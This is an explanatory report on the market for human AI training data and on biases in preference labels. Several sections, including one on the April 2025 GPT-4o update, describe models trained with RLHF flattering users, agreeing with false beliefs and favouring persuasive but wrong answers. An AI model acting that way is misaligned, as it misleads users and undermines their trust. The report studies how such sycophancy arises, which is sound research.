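For longer tasks, the laboratories also buy training environments, which are copies of workplace software where a model can practise. 硅星人 gives the example of an employer who writes only that they want to see someone in Shanghai next week and asks the assistant to arrange it. The model has to search old messages to work out who the person is, check the calendar for conflicts, and book the trip. The seller has to build a mail system, a calendar and a booking site that respond realistically to whatever the model does. After each attempt, the system has to undo every sent message and changed record. Some sellers buy the internal records of bankrupt companies to fill these copies with believable work.

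A program can confirm that the model sent an email, but not that it chose a sensible time for the meeting or attached the file the other person needed. Experts write criteria for those parts too, and 硅星人 reports that some tasks have 40 or 50 criteria and a few have more than 100. Most of this training is only partly verifiable, and its reward combines program checks with human taste.

Whether this supports the first claim depends on what counts as preference data. If it includes rubrics, which record what an expert prefers, then human preferences matter more than ever. A lawyer who writes a rubric criterion states a reason in advance, and a model can apply it to thousands of answers. Preference pairs are a narrower kind of data, since each records only which of two answers the lawyer chose, possibly without knowing why. DeepSeek-R1 and its successors have weakened the case for pairs much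 more than the case for human expertise.

Rubrics may also struggle when values conflict. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told The Verge that reinforcement learning relies on a single reward and handles conflicting values poorly. A rubric hides such conflicts in its points, since someone has to decide how many points of accuracy a kinder tone is worth. A person comparing two whole answers makes that trade-off without putting a number on it, which may be why Yang and colleagues' legal experts ranked answers much better by comparing them than by scoring them.

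In *Feeding the machine*, Edwin Chen, founder of the data company Surge AI, says that laboratories keep buying the older types of data alongside the new ones and calls the types "almost complementary". Chen has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells both, but Katya's second assignment suggests that it has some truth.

### The market for human training data

Nobody has good statistics on what the laboratories spend. Time magazine reported in 2025 that each leading laboratory was spending about $1 billion a year on human data. *Feeding the machine* gives rough estimates from investors and people in the industry of more than $10 billion in total spending that year, with the vast majority coming from about five companies, which would be closer to $2 billion each.

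The sellers' revenues give a partial check on these estimates.

| Company | Earlier revenue | Latest revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion in 2024 | $1.4 billion in 2025 |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | about $2 billion expected for 2025 |
| Mercor | about $360 million in 2025 | $614 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Snorkel AI | no public figure | up 18-fold in a year, amount not public |

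Chen gave Forbes Surge's 2024 revenue, and *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives the 2025 figure. Bloomberg reported both figures for Scale. Mercor's figures come from financial documents seen by The Information. In those documents, the half-year total is 70% higher than the total for all of 2025. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) reports Snorkel's growth rate and a valuation above $3.5 billion.

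The 2025 figures for Surge, Scale and Mercor add up to just under $4 billion, and some of Scale's revenue comes from AI applications and government contracts. If the $10 billion estimate is right, the remaining $6 billion or so must come from smaller sellers and from what the laboratories pay for directly. That is possible, since Turing, Handshake, Invisible and dozens of others sell similar work, but the estimate could also be too high.

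Mercor is an example of how quickly the market is growing and how few customers it depends on. Makers of large general-purpose models supplied about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and it has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About two-thirds of its revenue goes to its contractors, so revenue in this business is largely wages, and it rises when a company hires more expensive people even if they produce no more data.

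Chinese laboratories now buy from the American firms too. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies. The evidence for that figure is weak. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got it from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue, at most about $12 million, from Chinese laboratories. AfterQuery, a smaller seller, gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers.

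Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an investigation of the Chinese data trade, puts China's core budget for high-end data at one to two billion yuan, or very roughly $150 million to $300 million. This is lower than Forbes's estimate, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because Forbes's covers data-labelling services of every kind. Even so, these totals are uncertain by roughly a factor of two or three.

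ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, shows why a company with enormous amounts of user data would buy more. Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026) describes how the company turned from its own data to outside sellers over about 18 months. Public web pages contain finished reports, but rarely the false starts and corrections of the doctors, lawyers or programmers who produced them. ByteDance had hoped to learn from its own programmers' use of its coding model, but it didn't get that data because they preferred rival models. Its leaders had also ruled out training on competitors' answers. It set aside more than $10 million for coding data and now hires experts abroad at $50 to $250 an hour.

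### How much of the money buys comparisons

These totals don't give a separate figure for preference pairs. Surge, Scale and Mercor sell comparisons, written answers, rubrics, tasks, environments and tests of finished models, and they don't publish revenue for each. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for environments within its $500 million. AllMind AI's *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents* summarises a report that Anthropic was considering investing more than $1 billion in environments alone.

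Judging by prices, comparisons now seem to be a small part of the total. Lambert writes that getting the most out of human preference data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so even a few dozen such projects would take only a modest share of a $1 billion budget.

Rubrics can become expensive much faster. If a laboratory orders 100,000 rubrics, each takes ten hours to write, and the writers earn $45 an hour (the starting rate in the advertisement Katya answered), wages alone come to $45 million. At Mercor's margins, the laboratory would pay nearly $70 million for the rubrics for a single training run. Specialist lawyers and doctors would cost several times as much.

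Recordings of work cost even more. 硅星人 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $150 to $440, for one record of how a real user did a task, and around 10,000 yuan for a record of every step in a complete workplace task. For 10,000 yuan, a buyer could have paid for at least 2,000 of the human-checked pairs in Skywork-Reward-V2, though expert comparisons cost far more than those pairs did.

These are rough calculations from quoted prices, and a laboratory that buys comparisons from senior doctors on every medical answer could have a very different budget. Even so, they make it unsafe to cite a $1 billion data bill as evidence for RLHF or DPO, because most of the money could be going to material for training models with rubrics and verifiable rewards.

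### Demand and effect

An expensive part of training is not necessarily the part that improves the model most, but some writers treat spending on human data as a sign of how much the data helps. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* calls the expert-data business a "core determinant" of growing AI capabilities. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, plausibly estimates that high-quality human data for post-training costs more than the computing power.

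Laboratories don't always check whether the data they buy helps. 硅星人 reports that Chinese model companies have only recently begun to measure the return on the data they buy, by training with and without each supplier's data, and that they have dropped suppliers whose data turned out to be poor. Z Finance describes orders worth five million yuan that passed through so many subcontractors that the people doing the work earned 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. The first 5% of the delivery was done carefully to pass inspection, and the other 95% was padding, which still counts as spending on human data.

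Customers of data-labelling companies have also cut back at times, according to Stephanie Palazzolo, a reporter who covers AI. For that reason, she writes that these companies matter but are "not absolutely crucial". She mentions a year in which Scale missed its revenue and profit targets. Laboratories would presumably cut human data last if it determined how fast they could progress.

Testing the same model before and after it trains on a vendor's data gives better evidence, and EconoTimes reports one such result from Mercor. Mercor trained a large Qwen3.5 model on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. On a separate benchmark of 480 tasks, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. That is an impressive gain from fewer than 2,000 tasks, but Mercor sells the data and ran the test itself, and the result concerns tasks with a checkable outcome. No laboratory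 or vendor has published an equivalent figure for a purchase of human comparisons.

Outsiders' accounts of particular models are also inconclusive. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold Moonshot environments that played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model. A data supplier told 硅星人 that Kimi's developers rarely buy data from outside. Both accounts could be right if a few purchases mattered a great deal, but neither Moonshot nor Surge has published evidence of this.

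The leading laboratories buy human data from the same companies, which is evidence against another reading of the first claim, that this data is the scarce input that decides which laboratory pulls ahead. When Meta took a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025, Scale's other customers feared their secrets would be exposed and moved their orders elsewhere. Demand at Handshake tripled overnight. Within months Scale was again working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, at least to some extent, and none of them had visibly fallen behind because of the switch.

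Sellers may also offer one dataset to several laboratories, which spreads the cost of the experts' time. Some laboratories pay for exclusivity to gain an advantage. Z Finance reports that ByteDance's contracts can give it sole use of a dataset for a fixed period, or sole claim on a supplier's key staff. Exclusive data could put a laboratory ahead for a while, especially in a field such as medicine or finance where few people can write the tasks. But its rivals can hire other experts in the same field, and Mercor alone has about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week.

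## Errors and biases in human preference labels

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and when they agree, they may share a bias. The reward model can learn a shared bias and pass it on to the policy, and the bias can grow in the process.

### How often labellers agree

Stiennon and colleagues estimated that people agreed about 75% of the time on which summary was better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two datasets of more open-ended requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. For comparison, 75% agreement on an evenly balanced two-way choice is a kappa of 0.5.

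Many of these disagreements involved a clear preference. Excluding pairs on which every labeller chose a tie or a slight preference, labellers picked different winners in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, one labeller thought the first answer was significantly better while another thought the second was.

Annotator agreement can look higher in published datasets because their makers discard the worst disagreements. NVIDIA did this in the original release of HelpSteer2, and the very high agreement in HelpSteer3 was also measured after filtering.

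*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which trained in-house annotators and hired members of the public judged the same 209 pairs of answers, with the option to mark a tie. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the other 25.5%, one group chose a winner and the other marked a tie. Without a tie option, annotators would have had to guess on some of those pairs.

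People aren't always consistent with themselves either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. In the PRISM dataset, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs. In the PluriHarms dataset, they differed by that much on about a third. Some of these differences may have been justified, since the prompts were similar but not identical.

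### Carelessness, ambiguity and taste

A labeller who chose carelessly would change the label after a second look. When the request or the labelling instructions are ambiguous, labellers would agree if told which reading to use. When labellers differ in taste, they would still disagree however carefully they read.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disagreements and recorded what seemed to have caused them, often giving one pair several causes.

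| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. In another, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one answer, the model described itself as a server, and in the other, it printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable ways to interpret the request.

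Researchers who sorted disagreements between annotators by cause concluded that most came from taste and unclear requests, and relatively few from labelling mistakes. That is probably right, but the percentages are rough. The researchers agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of about 0.6), and it can be hard to tell an annotator who skimmed a long answer from one who dislikes long answers.

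Averaging votes doesn't separate these causes. Suppose three of four labellers prefer the long necklace answer. A majority vote records only that the long answer won, while keeping all four votes records a 75% preference, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a score gap of about 1.1. That gap is the same whether the fourth labeller clicked the wrong button, misunderstood the question or wanted a short answer.

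Policy training exaggerates the majority preference in the labels. If three of four annotators prefer a long answer to a short one, and the SFT model writes both equally often, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 writes the long one about 59,000 times as often as the short one. This does no harm if the fourth annotator chose the short answer by mistake, but if that vote reflected taste, a quarter of users will almost never get the answer they want.

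Trained reward models can favour one answer almost as strongly when labellers disagree as when they agree. On HelpSteer2's five-point scale, one model separated the two answers by an average of 1.57 points when labellers agreed on a winner and 1.34 when they strongly disagreed. Training on every vote instead of the majority label didn't solve the problem. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer was better at recognising the divisive pairs. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that majority voting can also under-represent particular social groups.

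### Length and formatting

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced a preference for length through every stage of RLHF, using 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions from the WebGPT dataset. The labels favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. After PPO, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Length accounted for 98% of the gain in reward.

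They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The judges were language models, which may also favor long answers. Balancing the comparisons by length removed the correlation with length, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the model had learned little besides length. On technical questions, where upvotes served as labels, about half of the reward gain came from qualities other than length.

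Formatting can also bias preference labels. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that voters on Chatbot Arena tended to prefer answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4 generally had the same preferences, but stronger. Given an answer with bold text and a copy with only the bold removed, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version 89.5% of the time.

A very small share of biased labels can affect a reward model. A reward model trained on about 71,600 pairs, filtered to exclude lists, picked the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding roughly 500 artificial pairs in which the list always won raised this to 77.5%. DPO on pairs ranked by the biased reward models produced policies that used more bold text and lists than the starting model. DPO with the reward model trained on the filtered data did too, so deleting the obvious examples isn't enough to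 prevent this.

In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert compares a Tülu 3 model's explanations of RLHF from before and after preference training. The first is four paragraphs of prose. The second gives similar information in numbered points with bold headings and is longer, even though the training included a correction for length. Lambert's explanation is that longer answers can seem more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly.

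Some of the bias comes from the reward model favoring some features of answers more than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, more structured, vaguer, more flattering or heavier with jargon. People mildly disliked these features on average. The correlation between the features and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's choices.

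The training data partly explains why the reward models conflicted with the human majority. When only one answer in a training pair had a list or similar structure, that answer won 65.5% of the time, though the dataset mixed human labels with machine-made pairs. The reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, which fell to 32.5% after adding training examples in which the rewritten answer lost.

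### Confident tone and opening words

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of confidence by telling models to answer either cautiously or with great authority, without showing crowdworkers those instructions. Judged against the researchers' own careful labels, the crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. The cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but crowdworkers thought they contained more.

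Crowdworkers passed the attention checks over 97% of the time, so their errors weren't simply due to inattention. First impressions seem to have affected their judgement. When an answer belonged to a different question, they marked it down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although the facts in it hadn't changed.

Assertive answers also got higher ratings for overall quality (correlation 0.68), so a reward model trained on such ratings could easily learn to reward confidence. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. This is consistent with RLHF having rewarded confidence but doesn't establish it, because the models differed in many other ways.

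The opening words of an answer can carry much of the training signal. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut off the ends of the answers in several preference datasets and trained reward models on what was left. For one dataset, reward model accuracy was 75.9% with full answers, 76.4% with the first 40% of each answer and 69.9% with the first quarter. Policies trained with DPO also differed from their starting model mostly in the first words they wrote.

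These results show that a reward model can predict most labels without learning to judge whether the end of an answer, such as the conclusion of a proof or the last function of a program, is right. They don't show that labellers stop reading early, because an answer that starts well often continues well, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets.

Irrelevant openings can also influence a reward model. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put short statements about identity in front of identical answers to legal questions from Reddit. One reward model scored the answer beginning "I am a woman" higher than the one beginning "I am a man" about 90% of the time. Adding "I am a woman" to only the worse answer in each pair cut the model's accuracy by 18 points. The training labels came from upvotes on ordinary comments, so nobody had deliberately chosen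 between such statements. The experiment did not train a policy on the reward model, but such a policy could learn to open with whatever words raise the score.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy at each stage of training. They counted both flattery and agreement with users who are wrong as sycophancy. They began with 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used those features to predict which answer the labeller had chosen.

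Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted labellers' preferences, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Labellers favoured both truthfulness and agreement with the user, which conflict when the user is wrong.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether the reward model for Claude 2 favored answers that agreed with a user's false belief over answers that corrected it. Anthropic had trained the reward model on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. In each prompt, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable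 answer scored higher 45% of the time.

During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and SFT must have contributed.

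*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how a small bias can grow. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises when the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. Suppose labellers choose the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.1. If the SFT model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and all answers of the same kind get the same score, the best policy with β = 0.1 agrees about 54% of the time. An SFT model that almost never agrees with false beliefs would hardly change.

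One study tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than those that did not. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, because they may share the misconception. Lambert mentions the same concern. But having different people write the prompts and label the answers makes long conversations hard to label, since someone has to pick a reply before the conversation can continue.

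The newest evidence weakens the idea that labellers simply like flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. They had an AI grader judge the user's claim and how far each answer supported it in three human preference datasets. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often labellers preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

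| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user was right, as it should be. Chatbot Arena's voters showed the opposite pattern on moral and personal questions. Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study their values, found little preference for agreement. The three datasets differ in their prompts, answers and labellers, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but the variation shows that this bias is not a fixed property of human judgement.

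AI labels also favour flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges picked the flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on AI scores, using rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model trained with those values played down. Giving already trained models a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, about seven points.

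### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

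The tests before release missed the new model's sycophancy, which none of the required evaluations measured. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal used in training. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in such a test even if its advice is bad.

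By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, and give long-term satisfaction more weight.

The episode is evidence more about usage signals, the traces of preference that people leave in ordinary use, than about paid comparisons. OpenAI didn't publish a test of the update with and without the thumbs data, so it is uncertain how much that data contributed to the problem. But the episode shows that a signal from hundreds of millions of users can make a model worse, and that feedback can be biased even when there is a lot of it.

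### Answers that labellers can't check

Anyone can compare two poems by reading them, but reading is not enough to judge a long program, a proof or advice on combining medicines. One false step makes a proof invalid, however good the other steps are, and a program can look tidy but fail on an unusual input. A labeller who can't find such errors has to rely on qualities that are easy to see, such as length, structure, confidence and agreement.

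Hosking and colleagues found that, even on ordinary tasks such as summaries and product descriptions, crowdworkers agreed less well on whether a model had made a factual error (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect) than on whether it had refused to answer (0.94). Refusals also lowered the crowdworkers' overall ratings far more than factual errors did.

Sharma and colleagues tested unaided judgement more directly by showing crowdworkers a truthful explanation and a persuasive answer supporting a misconception. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because each persuasive answer was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers in a similar way, so it may also produce persuasive false answers.

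AI assistance improves human labels most on factual questions. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 relabelling test, people checking AI labels did six points better than unaided people on objective choices, but only one point better on subjective ones. The test covered general questions, not long proofs or code.

The kind of assistance also matters. A search engine or a program that runs the code gives the labeller new evidence, whereas a chatbot that recommends a winner adds a judgment shaped by its own biases, including the preference for flattery and bold text found in LLM judges.

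### Subcontractors and chatbots

The people who do the work are sometimes not the people the laboratory thinks it is paying. Z Finance, relaying an investigation by 硅星人, traces the money in the five-million-yuan Chinese order that subcontractors padded. The laboratory budgeted 50 yuan for each legal, medical or programming question with its answer. The main contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan, and a regional subcontractor passed it on again at 12 to 15. The work was supposed to need professional knowledge, but college students did it for 3% to 6% of the original price.

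Buyers usually check only 3% to 5% of a delivery. A vendor can get away with padding everything after the first 5% only if the buyer checks the beginning. If the buyer instead picks ten items at random from the whole set, the chance that all ten come from the good 5% is about one in ten trillion.

According to Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher cited by Z Finance, many small data companies sell almost entirely synthetic data, which someone glances at before delivery. These accounts concern written questions and answers, and they don't measure how often paid labellers secretly ask a chatbot to choose between two answers.

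Labellers who cheat by consulting a chatbot would be hard to detect from agreement rates. Those who use the same chatbot will agree with each other more than honest labellers do, so a manager looking for consistent workers might reward them. NVIDIA banned the use of language models in labelling HelpSteer3, but such a ban is difficult to enforce on people working at home. A laboratory could therefore pay human rates for labels that an LLM produced.

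### What better instructions and tools can fix

Much of this evidence comes from people working in poor conditions. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers couldn't look anything up, and many labellers get only brief guidance. One could reasonably argue that better instructions and tools would remove many of the errors, and this seems true for some kinds.

Instructions help most with ambiguity. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers used a shared list of definitions to identify the human values in 200 HH-RLHF preferences. Their agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. This shows that clear definitions make people consistent, but the researchers were classifying text rather than choosing the better answer, so it doesn't show that clear definitions make preferences correct.

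Scoring each criterion separately may also reduce the influence of appearance. *From Lists to Emojis* reports weaker formatting biases in UltraFeedback, perhaps because GPT-4 had to score qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness individually. Hosking and colleagues expect precise instructions, examples and knowledgeable annotators to reduce the effect of first impressions but not eliminate it.

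Tools help labellers check facts that someone can look up or test, as they did for Liu and colleagues' annotators. They don't help much if the labeller can't tell whether the tool's output is right, so specialist work still needs a domain expert or a reliable automatic check.

Sycophancy is harder to write instructions for. Lambert observes that it is harder to detect and correct in training than length and formatting habits, and that the criteria given to labellers often don't cover it. Asking labellers to decide first whether the user's claim is true might help, at least when they can find out.

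Differences of taste remain after all of this, because instructions can settle them only by favouring one taste over another. A rule to prefer short answers would make labellers agree about the necklace question, but some users would still want the 356-word answer.

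## How a paid round of preference labelling runs and what it costs

A laboratory that wants human comparisons usually hires a data company to recruit the labellers, and the two work together for weeks. Lambert gives the fullest public description of such a contract, using an example that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. This is one insider's account, based partly on buying preference data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Lambert calls the example a smaller contract and says larger ones vary a lot. Buyers and vendors publish too little to show how typical it is, although Meta and Anthropic also reported collecting comparisons in weekly cycles.

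### Finding a vendor and agreeing on the work

Good labellers are in short supply, so vendors can choose their customers. Lambert compares getting a vendor's attention to getting Nvidia's newest chips, since both depend on who you know. Vendors favour well-known customers with large budgets, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Some vendors discount the first batches to win repeat business.

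Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which vendors delivered what they had promised in a signed contract only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. The default terms often forbid the buyer to release the results openly, which is probably one reason so little human preference data is public.

The buyer and vendor then agree on long written instructions for the labellers, which set priorities and cover awkward cases, such as when the more truthful answer is less polite. Outsiders rarely see these instructions. OpenAI published the ones for InstructGPT, which included pages of guidance on ranking answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but later deleted them. Lambert recovered a copy and put it online.

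The buyer also has to book the labellers' time. For mathematics and code, the buyer may have to do this weeks ahead, because vendors schedule their workers much as laboratories schedule their computers.

### Six weeks of batches

The vendor delivers the labels weekly, starting with small batches. The buyer uses the first weeks for calibration, checking the labels, finding where labellers have misunderstood the task and narrowing down what it wants. Buyers throw out much of this early data. Lambert says the goal is for the labels to visibly improve the model by week four or five.

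Suppose the vendor charges $5 a comparison, so $500,000 buys 100,000. The six batches might contain 5,000, 10,000, 15,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 25,000 comparisons. If the buyer discards the first two batches and half of the third, 77,500 comparisons are left, and each usable one has cost about $6.45.

Between batches, the buyer trains on the new labels, tests the result and gives the labellers access to the improved model, whose answers they compare in the next batch. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's later batches were generally larger because it had added labellers and the existing ones had become faster.

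The comparisons also got harder as the model improved. Annotators more often marked one answer as only negligibly better or said they were unsure, and less often expressed a strong preference. A buyer may therefore pay the same for a late label as for an early one but get a less certain judgement.

As its next generation of models improved, Meta wrote more complex prompts aimed at their remaining weaknesses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also describes regular quality checks, which Meta used to give annotators specific feedback. Such corrections require the buyer to examine the data while the vendor is still collecting it.

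### Why delays are expensive

On-policy labelling ties the vendor's schedule to the buyer's training schedule. If a training run slips by three weeks after the buyer has booked labellers, the buyer can have them judge an older model's answers or try to postpone the work. Lambert warns that postponing doesn't always work, because the vendor may have promised the same people to someone else.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated improvement of deployed chat models, gives some idea of how quickly preference data can go out of date. The developers tested each reward model on batches collected after its training data. Guessing would pick the preferred answer 50% of the time, and the reward models picked it about 55% to 60% of the time in one type of chat data and 50% to 55% in another. Accuracy rose once the developers added the new batch to the training data. For example,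 the reward model from late December 2024 reached 74.2% and 66.9% on that month's batches.

Old answers may not explain the whole drop, because the developers may have changed the prompts or the labellers between batches as well as the chat model. The older labels kept some value, since the newer reward models did as well as before, or slightly better, on earlier batches. For Llama 3, Meta kept old comparisons in the training data for its reward models, but not in the data for DPO.

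A buyer also needs a working training pipeline before the first batch arrives, because it can't find out what a model learns from the labels just by reading them. Suppose the instructions accidentally lead labellers to favour long answers. In the example above, a team that trains after week two could discover this when it has 15,000 labels. If it first trained after week six, it would have 100,000 labels with the same bias, and the labellers would have moved on to another customer.

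In Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, Lambert writes that his team at Hugging Face bought six weeks of human preference data when it had never worked with such data before. The team wasn't prepared enough to get meaningful gains on its tests, and in the last weeks it had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it wasn't confident in. Lambert thinks buyers have probably wasted millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the business.

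### What one comparison costs

Published prices for a single human label range from about eight cents to more than ten dollars. The lowest price comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection in which people labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for $416, or 8.3 cents each. That work is much simpler than comparing two answers.

*Balancing the Budget* (2025) uses an estimate of $0.50 to $1 for a person to label one training example. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) calculate a cost of $1.30 to $1.55 per preference pair. They divided the crowdworker costs of a 2022 data collection, at least $60,000, by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it produced, so their figure covers only the workers' labour. Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while AI feedback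 costs less than a cent.

The human-checked pairs in Skywork-Reward-V2 were cheaper, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. Liu and colleagues report that a pair took 10 seconds to five minutes, and that fewer than 20 annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months. That is around 80,000 to 120,000 labels, at a total cost of roughly $8,000 to $80,000.

These figures probably understate what another team would have to pay. Some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay to speed up the work. The annotators also saved time because language models had already checked many of the answers for correctness. At 70 cents for a five-minute pair, the labour would cost only $8.40 an hour.

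Skywork also avoided the deadlines in Lambert's example, because its annotators judged answers that already existed in public datasets. Liu and colleagues first tried generating new answers to the prompts but found it too expensive at scale. At the Skywork annotators' pace, a six-week contract would produce only 12,000 to 18,000 labels, far too few for a laboratory that wants 100,000 comparisons of its latest model's answers.

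### What an expert's hour costs

Specialists cost much more. The job board AITraining.jobs tracks advertised pay for AI training work, and on 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles with an hourly rate. The table uses figures from its *The AI Training Rate Card* to show the highest and lowest median hourly rates among platforms in four fields.

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median |
|---|---|---|
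| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Location explains part of these pay differences, since some platforms hire mainly in poorer countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offers more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same broad kind of work, though roles grouped this way can require very different levels of experience. The rates cover AI training work in general, including writing tasks and rubrics, not just preference labelling, and advertised rates may differ from what people earn.

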